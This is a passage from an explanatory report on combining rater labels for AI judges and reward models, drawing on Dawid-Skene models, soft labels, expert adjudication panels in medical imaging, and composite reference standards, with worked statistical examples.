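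People disagree about many of the sentence pairs in the main experiment, so a judge that departs from the majority of 100 people may not be wrong. When Kohli checked the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine AI judges. The human figure is probably too high, because Kohli treats the majority vote of the same raters as the truth, so a blind spot that most of them shared would not count as an error.

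### Working out who is reliable from the votes alone

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. *Latent class models* try to do better without any trusted labels. They treat the true label as a hidden category and estimate it together with each rater's error rates. The best-known version is the Dawid-Skene method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. For items with two possible labels it works as follows:

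1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that rater's sensitivity and specificity, and estimate the prevalence from the share of positive labels.
3. Use these estimates to calculate, for each item, the probability that the true label is positive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

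The third step can overrule the majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, two raters who are right 60% of the time prefer B, and either response is equally likely to be better. If A is better, the probability of these three votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If B is better, it is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The votes are four times as likely if A is better, so the method gives A a probability of 80%.

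A method can estimate raters' accuracy without knowing any right answers because accurate raters agree with each other more often than careless ones do. Three raters are enough in principle. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers for estimating seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. The method also has to assume that the raters are better than chance, because reversing all the labels would fit the votes equally well.

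The multiplication in the third step is valid only if the raters' errors are independent. When raters share errors, the Dawid-Skene method treats the resulting agreement as evidence of accuracy. Two raters with the blind spot described earlier agree on 70.5% of pairs, while independent raters with the same accuracy of 75% would agree on only 62.5%. Independent raters would have to be right 82% of the time to agree on 70.5% of pairs, so the method estimates their accuracy at 82%. With three such raters, every pattern of votes is exactly as common as it would be among independent raters with 82% accuracy, so the mistake can't be detected from the votes alone. The method would estimate that the majority vote is right on 91% of pairs, when the true figure is 81%.

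In Kohli's main experiment, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the simple majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it was 0.8 points better than the vote. Klie and colleagues found only two dataset papers that used the method. They regret this because more sophisticated ways of combining votes have produced better labels in other studies, but for AI judges, little seems to be lost by using a majority vote instead.

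### Asking the same judge ten times

Some developers ask one AI judge the same question several times and take the majority of its ratings. The ratings can vary because language models choose their words partly at random. To test how much this repetition adds, Zhang and Martinez had seven models judge 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. On the part of the benchmark where half the answers were correct, the correlation between repeated ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones by Kish's formula.

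Taking the majority of a judge's repeated ratings removes random errors but not systematic ones. In a simulation with uncorrelated ratings, the majority of ten ratings was right on 99.6% of items, compared with 86% for a single rating. When the correlation between ratings was 0.9, both were right on about 86%.

A latent class model that assumes independence does badly on such data. Most answers receive either no passes or ten. If the ratings were independent, this much agreement would be likely only for a judge that almost never makes mistakes, so the model estimates very low error rates. Zhang and Martinez fitted it to 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and in all 42 it underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect answers that the judge passes never contained the true value.

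Their alternative is a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each answer its own probability of passing. For incorrect answers, these probabilities vary around the judge's average rate of wrongly passing them. A judge with an average of 20% might pass one incorrect answer nearly every time and four others almost never. One extra parameter describes how strongly ratings of the same answer are correlated. Estimating it generally takes at least five ratings per answer, rather than the three needed for the simpler model.

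This made the intervals much more reliable. On the balanced part of the benchmark, 90% of the 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly passed answers contained the true value. But the intervals averaged 53 points wide, twelve times as wide as before, so they often gave little information about how good the judge was. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the model's estimate of the sum of the error rates was still about 19 points too low.

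A few trusted labels helped more. For the least informative judges, with a J of about 0.16, revealing the true labels of five to seven answers cut the typical error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 points to 3. Zhang and Martinez chose those answers so that their share of correct ones matched that of the whole set, and they acknowledge that this exaggerates the benefit. The trusted labels did not improve the verdicts on the remaining answers, and a reward model needs good verdicts on individual answers.

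*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* addresses the harder case of several different judges and directly models their tendency to agree. It proves that methods assuming independence can stay worse than the best possible method however many judges a developer adds, and it reports better results on three real datasets. Such a model still needs extra information or an extra assumption to tell shared errors from shared knowledge, as the example with three raters shows.

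### Split votes and contested cases

Even a panel that uses its evidence perfectly loses information when it has to answer yes or no. Jenniskens (2019), in *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 400 are sick. The panel sees the results of two tests with independent errors. One test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and the other has 90% for both.

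| First test | Second test | People | Actually sick | Probability of disease | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 300 | 288 | 96% | Sick |
| Negative | Positive | 120 | 72 | 60% | Sick |
| Positive | Negative | 140 | 32 | 23% | Healthy |
| Negative | Negative | 440 | 8 | 2% | Healthy |

The panel gives each group the more likely verdict and is wrong about 100 people. If researchers use its verdicts to evaluate a new test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%, they will measure a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76%. The panel gives the group with a 60% probability of disease the same verdict as the group with a 96% probability, although 48 of the 120 people in the 60% group are healthy.

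Jenniskens advises against dropping the two uncertain groups, because the new test would then be judged only on easy cases and look too good. The effect depends on whether the uncertain cases are also hard for the new test. If it is right for 80% of people in all four groups, dropping the uncertain ones brings its measured sensitivity to 78% and its specificity to 79%, closer to the true 80% than before. If it is instead right for 90% of people in the two clear groups and only 52% in the uncertain ones, it is still right for 80% overall, but without the uncertain groups its measured sensitivity is 87% and its specificity 89%. This second case seems more realistic, since a patient with unusual symptoms is likely to be hard to classify with several tests.

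AI developers drop contested cases fairly often. Klie and colleagues found 46 papers that mentioned filtering out poor items, and 29 of those filtered by rater agreement. HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings used to train reward models, originally left out examples with high disagreement. A reward model tested only on the remaining examples will probably look better than it would on the full range of responses it has to score in training.

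The alternative is a *soft label*, which keeps the uncertainty by recording a probability or a share of votes, such as 60%, instead of a yes or no. In Jenniskens's example, soft labels can recover the new test's true accuracy. The earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge passes also works for each group here if the probability of disease replaces the share of correct answers. The new test would be positive for 77.6% of the group with a 96% probability of disease and for 21.1% of the group with a 2% probability. Only a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% fit both figures. This works because the probabilities are exactly right and the new test's errors are independent of the other two tests' errors. Neither condition is safe to assume with real experts. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend asking experts for probabilities, but say the methods for calculating accuracy from them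 still need development.

Soft labels are easy to use in training a reward model. If three of five raters prefer response A, the penalty for a predicted probability $P$ that A wins becomes

$$-\left[0.6\log P + 0.4\log(1-P)\right],$$

which is smallest when $P$ is 60%, a lead of about 0.4 points for A. With a majority label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the lead grows, so training pushes the two scores apart as if all five raters had agreed. Developers get the same effect as a soft label by entering the five votes as five separate labels.

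### Disagreement without error

A split vote can mean that the case is hard and some raters got it wrong. It can also mean that the two responses are about equally good, or that the raters want different things. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), 22 people split evenly between two summaries of a post about planning a road trip across the United States. The summaries say nearly the same thing, so it would be strange to call half of the raters wrong.

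In a study first circulated in 2024, Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how common the different causes of diverging preferences are. They used MultiPref, with four raters for each of 10,000 pairs of responses, and the full version of HelpSteer2, with three to five raters for each of 12,000 pairs. Raters had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely reasons, often more than one per pair.

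| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Taste and unclear requests explained most of the disagreement, but errors played a part in up to a quarter of the contested pairs. A developer who assumed that all disagreement reflects taste would miss those errors. These figures are rough, because the researchers inferred the reasons from the text without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately on what the reasons were.

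Reward models do not learn by themselves to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on majority labels and others on every rater's individual label, which amounts to using soft labels. The models trained on individual labels were less confident overall, but neither kind gave the two responses in a contested pair noticeably closer scores than the two in an agreed pair. Using the gap between scores to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

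One reason may be that a single score can't show whether raters disagree. A response that everyone finds mediocre and one that half the raters love and half hate might both deserve a 3 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of scores, with an average and a spread. These models picked the preferred response about as often as ordinary reward models. Given one pair of responses that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, the models identified the contested pair 58% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A variant that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 65%, which is better but still far from reliable.

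A panel of AI judges cannot easily fill this gap, because AI judges often disagree about different items than people do. In Kohli's main experiment, the correlation between the two kinds of disagreement was only 0.30.

Contested pairs can also be useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a range of agreement levels, or at random. The model trained on a range was the most accurate on a random test set, and the model trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The selection also changed which qualities the models scored highly. The high-agreement model's scores correlated strongly with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.72) and weakly with ratings of coherence (0.29). For the model trained on a range, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.53. This was one small experiment on one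 task, but it suggests that dropping contested pairs may change which qualities a reward model scores highly, as well as its accuracy.

### Separate models for separate groups

If raters want different things, a developer could give each group the answers it prefers by training a separate reward model for each group, or a single model that takes the group as an input. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones. A majority vote always favours the short answer, so a policy trained on those labels will give everyone short answers, including the 40% who want detailed ones. Soft labels don't solve this, because the short answer still gets the higher score.

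But groups are hard to define and expensive to label. Dividing the same number of labels among five equal groups makes each group's estimates about 2.2 times as uncertain. People of the same age or nationality also differ in how much detail they want. A developer has to know or guess which group a new user belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evidence that group-specific reward models work, it was thin, because earlier studies had mostly tested them on disagreements that the researchers had simulated. On factual questions, if many people in a group believe a false claim, a reward model trained on their labels will reward answers that repeat it.

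It therefore makes most sense to use separate models for matters of taste and a single standard for whether an answer is correct. Even for taste, it is often simpler for users to say what they want, such as a short answer. When a request is unclear, the AI system can ask what the user meant, but the labels have to allow for this. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave responses that asked for clarification an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for responses that covered several interpretations. A developer who used that judge's scores as labels would train the policy to stop asking.

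## When do discussion and adjudication give better labels than a vote?

Discussion and adjudication give better labels than a vote when one rater has noticed something the others missed and can show it to them. A majority vote ignores the raters' reasons, so if two doctors see nothing on an X-ray and a third notices a hairline fracture, the third is outvoted. In a discussion, the third doctor can point to the fracture. Discussion and adjudication help much less with errors that all the raters share. When raters disagree because they want different things, forcing them to agree hides information that a split vote would have kept.

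### Four types of panel

In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed 318 medical studies from 2012 to 2022 that used an expert panel as the reference standard. The typical panel had three members. The review distinguishes four types of panel, which would treat the X-ray differently:

| Type | Share of studies | What happens to the X-ray |
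|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | The doctors never confer. A preset rule combines their verdicts, and a majority rule gives "no fracture". |
| Consensus | 27% | The doctors discuss the X-ray from the start and try to agree. |
| Staged | 11% | Each doctor first records a verdict alone. They discuss the X-ray because their verdicts differ. |
| Tiebreaker | 8% | Each doctor first records a verdict alone. Another expert then looks at the X-ray and decides. |

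The other 21% of studies did not make clear how the panel decided.

Staged and tiebreaker panels, the two types that use adjudication, record each expert's opinion before that expert hears anyone else's. Researchers can therefore count how many verdicts adjudication changed, which they can't do for a consensus panel because it doesn't record those initial opinions.

A tiebreaker gives better labels than a majority vote only if they have more skill, time or information than the first two raters. If all three people are right 80% of the time, make independent errors and don't see each other's verdicts, the label is right about 90% of the time with a tiebreaker. A majority vote of the same three people gives the same labels, since the third vote only matters when the first two differ. The tiebreaker still saves money, because only 32% of items need a third opinion.

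Some panels drop the cases they can't settle. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, for example, excluded eyes that received a different grade from each of three graders. Kellerhuis and colleagues, like Jenniskens, advise against this. One danger is that it removes most of the serious cases. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, 36 patients had more than mild eye disease, and the three specialists agreed on the severity for only two of them.

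### A direct comparison in eye disease

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is the best direct comparison of voting and discussion. It covers diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade the disease from photographs as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the most advanced stage.

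Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs. They then reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed at all, and discussed it until they reached a consensus. Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions graded the same photographs. Krause and colleagues measured how well each grader detected moderate or worse disease, with the adjudicated grades as the reference standard:

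| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Retina specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The majority grade was better than any single specialist's, but it missed 25 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease. For 22 of those 25, the majority grade was no disease. Among the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, the adjudicated grade differed from the majority grade on 113. It was higher on 97 and lower on 16, so adjudication mainly found disease that most of the specialists had missed or underrated.

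A retina specialist examined the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which accounted for 36% of the differences. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens, which the ophthalmologists usually mistook for disease. In 16%, the two groups disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

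In a discussion, one person can point to a spot that others missed, and they can then look at it. Discussion also helps with artefacts, because the same speck of dust appears in many photographs. Once the specialists had recognised it, they could discount it in all of them.

Other disagreements came from the grading rules. For instance, the written definitions left unclear whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they worked, and this resolved many of the initial disputes. Through discussion, they also found that they had been using different rules for macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina. Some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a sign of it, while the study's protocol set the limit at one disc diameter. They then reassessed the affected photographs.

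The study does not show how much of the improvement came from discussion. The specialists also looked at the disputed photographs a second time, and some might have spotted a missed microaneurysm without any help. A useful control would have been to tell them only that a photograph was disputed and ask each of them to grade it again alone. This would be cheap to try with AI or human raters before paying for a discussion.

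### When the consensus is the yardstick

This study defined the consensus as correct, so if two specialists talked the third out of a correct grade, that grade would count as an error. The specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so if all three missed a microaneurysm and agreed on the grade, discussion would not correct the mistake.

This makes the specialists' errors look more independent than they probably were. If their errors were independent, the three individual sensitivities would give the majority vote a sensitivity of about 87%, close to the measured 88.1%. But a photograph that all three wrongly graded as healthy would count as healthy, so this worst kind of shared error could not appear in the figures.

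Even so, there is some indirect evidence that the adjudicated grades were better. Krause and colleagues trained software to detect the disease and tried giving it sharper images. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that the software scores a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised accuracy by less than one percentage point when measured against the majority grades, but from 95.2% to 98.4% when measured against the adjudicated grades.

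A likely reason is that the majority had graded 58 of the 125 photographs with mild disease as healthy. When sharper images let the software find a tiny lesion in one of these, the finding counted as a false alarm under the majority grades. A developer with only those grades might have concluded that sharper images were not worth using.

Voting does well on reproducibility, which is separate from accuracy. *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) repeated three grading methods with different readers on photographs of 129 eyes. A majority vote gave slightly more consistent grades than either a single reader or two readers with a senior adjudicator. However, the vote left 11% of the images without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for the other methods, so some of its consistency may have come from leaving out hard images.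 The paper recommends adjudication.

### Cheap labels for training, adjudicated labels for tuning

Adjudication takes too much expert time to use on every training example. Krause and colleagues trained their software on more than 1.6 million photographs with unadjudicated grades. They used a separate set of 3,737 adjudicated photographs for *tuning*, which means choosing settings such as image resolution and network design. The adjudicated set was 0.22% the size of the training set.

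The final software had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 92.3% for moderate or worse disease. Its area under the curve was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier version of the software (0.934 in the abstract of the 2018 journal version of *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*). Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of this improvement, but they also used more training images, sharper images and a newer network, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these changes.

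The same division of labour seems promising for reward models. A developer could train several reward models on cheap preference labels, then use a few thousand adjudicated pairs to choose the best one. With 3,737 pairs, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about one percentage point. The developer could also use the adjudicated pairs as the calibration set for correcting an AI judge's pass rate.

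An adjudicated set can expose a reward model that has copied the original raters' preference for confident wrong answers, which held-out labels from the same raters cannot do. For this to work, the experts must check the facts and also review pairs on which the original raters agreed. But tuning can only choose among the models the developer has trained. If all of them learned to reward confidence, the developer can pick the least affected one but will need better training labels to remove the problem.

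### How panel members influence one another

In a discussion, raters can correct or mislead each other. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, note that this influence can be beneficial or harmful, and that more research is needed on whether group decisions are better than individual ones.

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, watched three sleep technologists settle disagreements about recordings of sleeping patients. Some disagreements disappeared without further argument when the technologists changed their display settings, because they had been viewing the same data in different ways. The discussion also sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. The researchers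 therefore hid the experts' identities and backgrounds in the online version, which they used for a study with 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases.

Panels can work well without meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person. The other four worked online, where the specialists took turns reviewing the disputed photographs until they resolved their disagreements. Two of the online panels also used a rubric with questions about individual features of the disease.

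The researchers measured each online panel's agreement with the in-person panel by weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two online panels without the rubric scored 0.948 and 0.943, and the two with it scored 0.921 and 0.963. The rubric did not clearly improve agreement, but the panels that used it needed fewer rounds to settle disputes. These scores are good evidence that different panels reach similar verdicts by this method, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, since retina specialists have similar training and may miss the same things.

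AI developers could use the same procedure for preference labels by having raters write down their reasons and review each other's without knowing who wrote them. The written reasons can also be useful later. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care workers received feedback on their labelling errors. Those who also saw the experts' discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only which labels were wrong.

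### Errors that never reach the adjudicator

Adjudicating only the disagreements saves a lot of work, but it leaves every error the raters share uncorrected. If two raters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of items, they disagree on 32%, and both are wrong on 4%. Even a perfect adjudicator can raise the accuracy only to 96%, because the raters agree on the 4% they both get wrong, so the adjudicator never sees those items.

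If the raters' errors are correlated, the result is worse:

| Correlation between errors | Raters disagree | Both wrong | Final accuracy, perfect adjudicator | Final accuracy, adjudicator right on 90% of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4% | 96% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 7% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 10% | 90% | 88% |

Each rater is right 80% of the time in all three rows. As the correlation rises, the raters agree more often, so the project looks better and needs less adjudication, but the final labels get worse. The bottom row is realistic for AI judges, since the average correlation in Kohli's main experiment was 0.39.

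Adding a third rater at the start helps if the raters' errors are independent. All three would then be wrong on 0.8% of items, but 48% of items would need adjudication instead of 32%.

A better safeguard is to also send the adjudicator a random sample of the agreed items, without revealing that the raters agreed. The developer can then estimate how many errors remain among the agreed labels. In a sample of 300, a perfect adjudicator would find about 18 errors if the raters' errors were independent, and about 39 if the correlation was 0.4. The check fails if the adjudicator makes the same mistakes as the raters, so it helps to choose someone with different training or access to better evidence. A different shortcut is to accept any label on which a human and the model under test agree, as *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* did for some images,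 but this introduces additional biases.

### Expert labels for AI answers

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for verifiers, uses a tiebreaker panel. At least two annotators judged whether a language model's answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. If they agreed, their label stood; otherwise, a more experienced "meta-annotator" saw both labels and decided.

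One item shows that this task requires some judgment. The question was whether an investigation team had sufficient resources, and the reference answer was "no". The model's output was "No", but with the explanation that the text did not contain enough information to tell. The final label counts this as correct. An annotator could reasonably object that the model had declined to answer, and a panel would need a rule for such cases.

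For the standard version of the benchmark, the annotators also saw a provisional label from the language model Llama-3.3-70B. When Yan and colleagues tested this model on the finished benchmark, its verdicts matched the final labels only 83% of the time, so the annotators did not just accept its suggestions. But if both annotators accepted the same wrong suggestion, the meta-annotator would never see the item. The annotators received no provisional labels for VerifyBench-Hard, a version made from answers on which five language models had split three to two. This was sensible, because a model's suggestions are most likely to be wrong on hard items.

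For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, physicians wrote grading criteria that an AI judge applies to each response. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. To test the judge, physicians independently applied the criteria to a sample of responses.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%. Since 94% of the cases had only two physicians, most disagreements were ties that a majority vote could not settle. If every case had a right verdict and the physicians' errors were independent, this rate would mean that each physician was right about 87% of the time and that both were wrong in about 2% of cases. If physicians tend to make the same errors, both could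 be wrong much more often.

Without adjudication, it is hard to tell whether an AI judge is better or worse than the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B as a judge on the same cases. The model's agreement with individual physicians was 0.698, while the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.672, measured by macro F1, which gives equal weight to both verdicts and has a maximum of 1. The model may have made better decisions, or it may only have been more consistent. Experts could help settle this by reviewing the cases on which the model and the physicians differed, along with a sample of the others.

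Another option is to compare the experts' work with an outside source. *Position* (2026) used a language model and manual checks to compare the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with clinical guidelines. After setting aside 150 criteria that were not about medicine, it found that the guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985 (89%) and contradicted 28 (about 3%). The paper allows for an error rate of up to 3% in its own checks, so the exact number of contradictions is uncertain. Still, experts can review the short list of suspect criteria, even those that nobody on the original panel had objected to.

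### Errors, missing information and tastes

Whether discussion helps depends on why the raters disagree. In the HealthBench data, differences in how strict physicians were overall seldom caused the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information mattered more. Another group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

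| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians agree on how a good answer should handle an open medical question, even if they could not answer it themselves. When a patient leaves out something important, one physician may want the AI system to ask about it, while another accepts an answer that covers the likely possibilities.

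Raters can't recover facts missing from a conversation by discussing it. The developer can add the facts to the conversation, or set a policy for when the system should ask for them. But this would not remove most of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

The workflow in *Judgment Sieve* (2023) makes a similar distinction by measuring ambiguity and disagreement separately. It then collects more context for the ambiguous items and arranges a discussion for the disputed ones. The discussions also produce new guidelines. This seems better than sending every split vote to a panel, because it doesn't waste the panel's time on questions that no one has enough information to answer.

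Disagreements about rules need different treatment from disagreements about taste. The retina specialists' labels became more consistent when they agreed on a common rule, which was to use one disc diameter instead of two. AI developers can also set common rules for questions such as whether "No, the text does not say" matches the answer "no". They should write each rule down, because another panel could reasonably choose the opposite.

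When raters disagree over taste, having them apply a common rule can make the labels worse. If three raters want a short answer and two want a detailed one, discussion may produce a unanimous label for the short answer, even though the two who wanted detail had made no error. The developer then loses the split that a soft label would have recorded. Length, formatting and taste caused much of the disagreement in the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, so discussing every contested pair would probably erase such splits often.

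One remedy is to let raters leave a disagreement unresolved. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, put online workers into groups of three, with one dissenter in each group. The workers discussed either whether a text was sarcastic, which is partly subjective, or whether it stated a certain fact about a person or place. After two rounds of anonymous chat, each worker privately chose one of the original labels or "irresolvable". The study found that discussion can make answers more accurate, and that how likely a group was to resolve a dispute depended partly on the reasons for it.

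For preference labels, raters could first discuss whether each response is accurate and follows the instructions, since evidence can settle many of those questions. They could then vote privately on which response they prefer, and the developer could keep the split in the votes. This would correct a rater who had missed a false claim without pressing anyone to change their taste.

### Describing the panel

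Readers can judge a panel's labels only if the researchers explain how the panel worked, and medical researchers often don't. Bertens and colleagues examined 81 studies that used panels and found that 83% left out key information. Only 36% included any information on how the panel handled disagreements, and only 21% gave a figure for agreement. Many reported only a "consensus diagnosis", which could mean that the experts had met and discussed each patient, or just that there was more than one expert.

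The review groups the items to report under four headings. VerifyBench gives enough detail to illustrate them for AI labels:

| What to report | In VerifyBench |
|---|---|
| **Panel members:** their number, expertise and experience, and whether the same people judge every case | Four annotators, from undergraduate to master's level, and two doctoral students as meta-annotators, each assigned to certain subjects |
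| **Information:** what the panel saw, in what form, and what the researchers withheld | The question, the reference answer and the model's answers. Annotators saw provisional labels for the standard version but not for the hard one |
| **Decision:** whether members first judge alone, which cases skip the full panel, which verdicts are possible, and how the panel settles disagreements | At least two annotators judge separately. Agreed labels stand, and a meta-annotator settles the rest as correct or incorrect. Annotators can skip items or mark them as unsuitable |
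| **Validity:** how well members agree, whether the panel would repeat its verdicts, and how these compare with another standard | In training experiments, a verifier that scored higher on the benchmark selected better training data than one that scored much lower |

The validity check in the last row is useful but fairly easy to pass, because the two verifiers had accuracies of about 95% and 73%. Even labels with many errors could correctly rank two verifiers that far apart.

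Repeatability is easier to test. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, two panels of three experts divided the patients between them, but both panels assessed 20 of them so that the researchers could compare their verdicts. A labelling project with several teams could do this with little extra work. It should also report how many items went to adjudication, how often the adjudicator overruled the majority, and how many errors turned up in a sample of the agreed labels.

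## Can a written rule that combines several checks replace the panel?

A written rule can replace a panel when several decent checks exist, they make different mistakes, and someone can work out in advance how to combine them. It works badly when the right verdict depends on something the rule leaves out.

In medicine, a written rule that combines several tests is called a composite reference standard. It assigns a diagnosis to every possible pattern of test results. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a typhoid study that combined blood culture with PCR, a test for the bacterium's genetic material. The study counted a patient as infected if either test was positive.

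For a patient with a negative culture and a positive PCR, a panel could also consider a recent course of antibiotics noted in the file, whereas the rule gives every patient with those two results the same diagnosis. But readers can see exactly how the researchers reached each diagnosis, and another team can repeat the process. The rule still involves judgment, because somebody has to choose the tests and decide how to combine them. Naaktgeboren and colleagues consider this the most obvious weakness of the method.

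### "Either" and "both"

With two tests, the rule can count a patient as sick if either test is positive, or only if both are. Let the tests have sensitivities $Se_1$ and $Se_2$ and specificities $Sp_1$ and $Sp_2$, with independent errors. The "either" rule misses a sick patient only if both tests do, and clears a healthy patient only if both tests do:

$$Se_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-Se_1)(1-Se_2), \qquad Sp_{\text{either}} = Sp_1\,Sp_2$$

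For the "both" rule it is the other way round:

$$Se_{\text{both}} = Se_1\,Se_2, \qquad Sp_{\text{both}} = 1-(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

If each test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, the results are:

| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 70% | 95% | 0.65 |
| Either test positive | 91% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Both tests positive | 49% | 99.75% | 0.49 |

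The choice of rule can considerably change the measured accuracy of the index test. Naaktgeboren and colleagues give an example of 100 patients and a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. Culture and microscopy were both positive in 26 patients, and only one was positive in another 18. The rapid test was positive in 14 of those 18. Under the "either" rule, which counts a patient as infected if at least one of the two checks is positive, these 14 are true positives, and the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98%. Under the "both" rule, which requires two positive results, they are false positives, and sensitivity is 96% and specificity is 80%.

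Despite its higher J, "either" can be the worse rule for measuring an index test's sensitivity, because the reference standard's false positives lower the measured value. If a tenth of patients are sick, an index test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% has a measured sensitivity of 59% against one of the tests above, 51% against "either", and 86% against "both".

### Why adding tests can make the standard worse

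Each test added to an "either" rule can catch only the sick patients that all the earlier tests missed, but it can give a false alarm for any healthy patient. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, prove that sensitivity therefore rises at the expense of specificity unless every test has perfect specificity. With more tests of the same quality as before, the "either" rule performs as follows:

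| Number of tests | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong labels per 1,000 patients, half sick | Wrong labels per 1,000 patients, a tenth sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 95.0% | 175 | 75 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 90.3% | 94 | 97 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 85.7% | 85 | 131 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 81.5% | 97 | 168 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 77.4% | 114 | 204 |

Three tests are best when half of the patients are sick, but if only a tenth are sick, adding even a second test does more harm than good.

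The table assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, adding another test helps less. With a correlation of 0.4 between the errors of two tests among sick patients, the "either" rule has a sensitivity of 83% instead of 91%. Correlated errors among healthy patients weaken the "both" rule, because its main advantage is that two false alarms seldom coincide. With the same correlation of 0.4, its specificity drops from 99.75% to about 98%.

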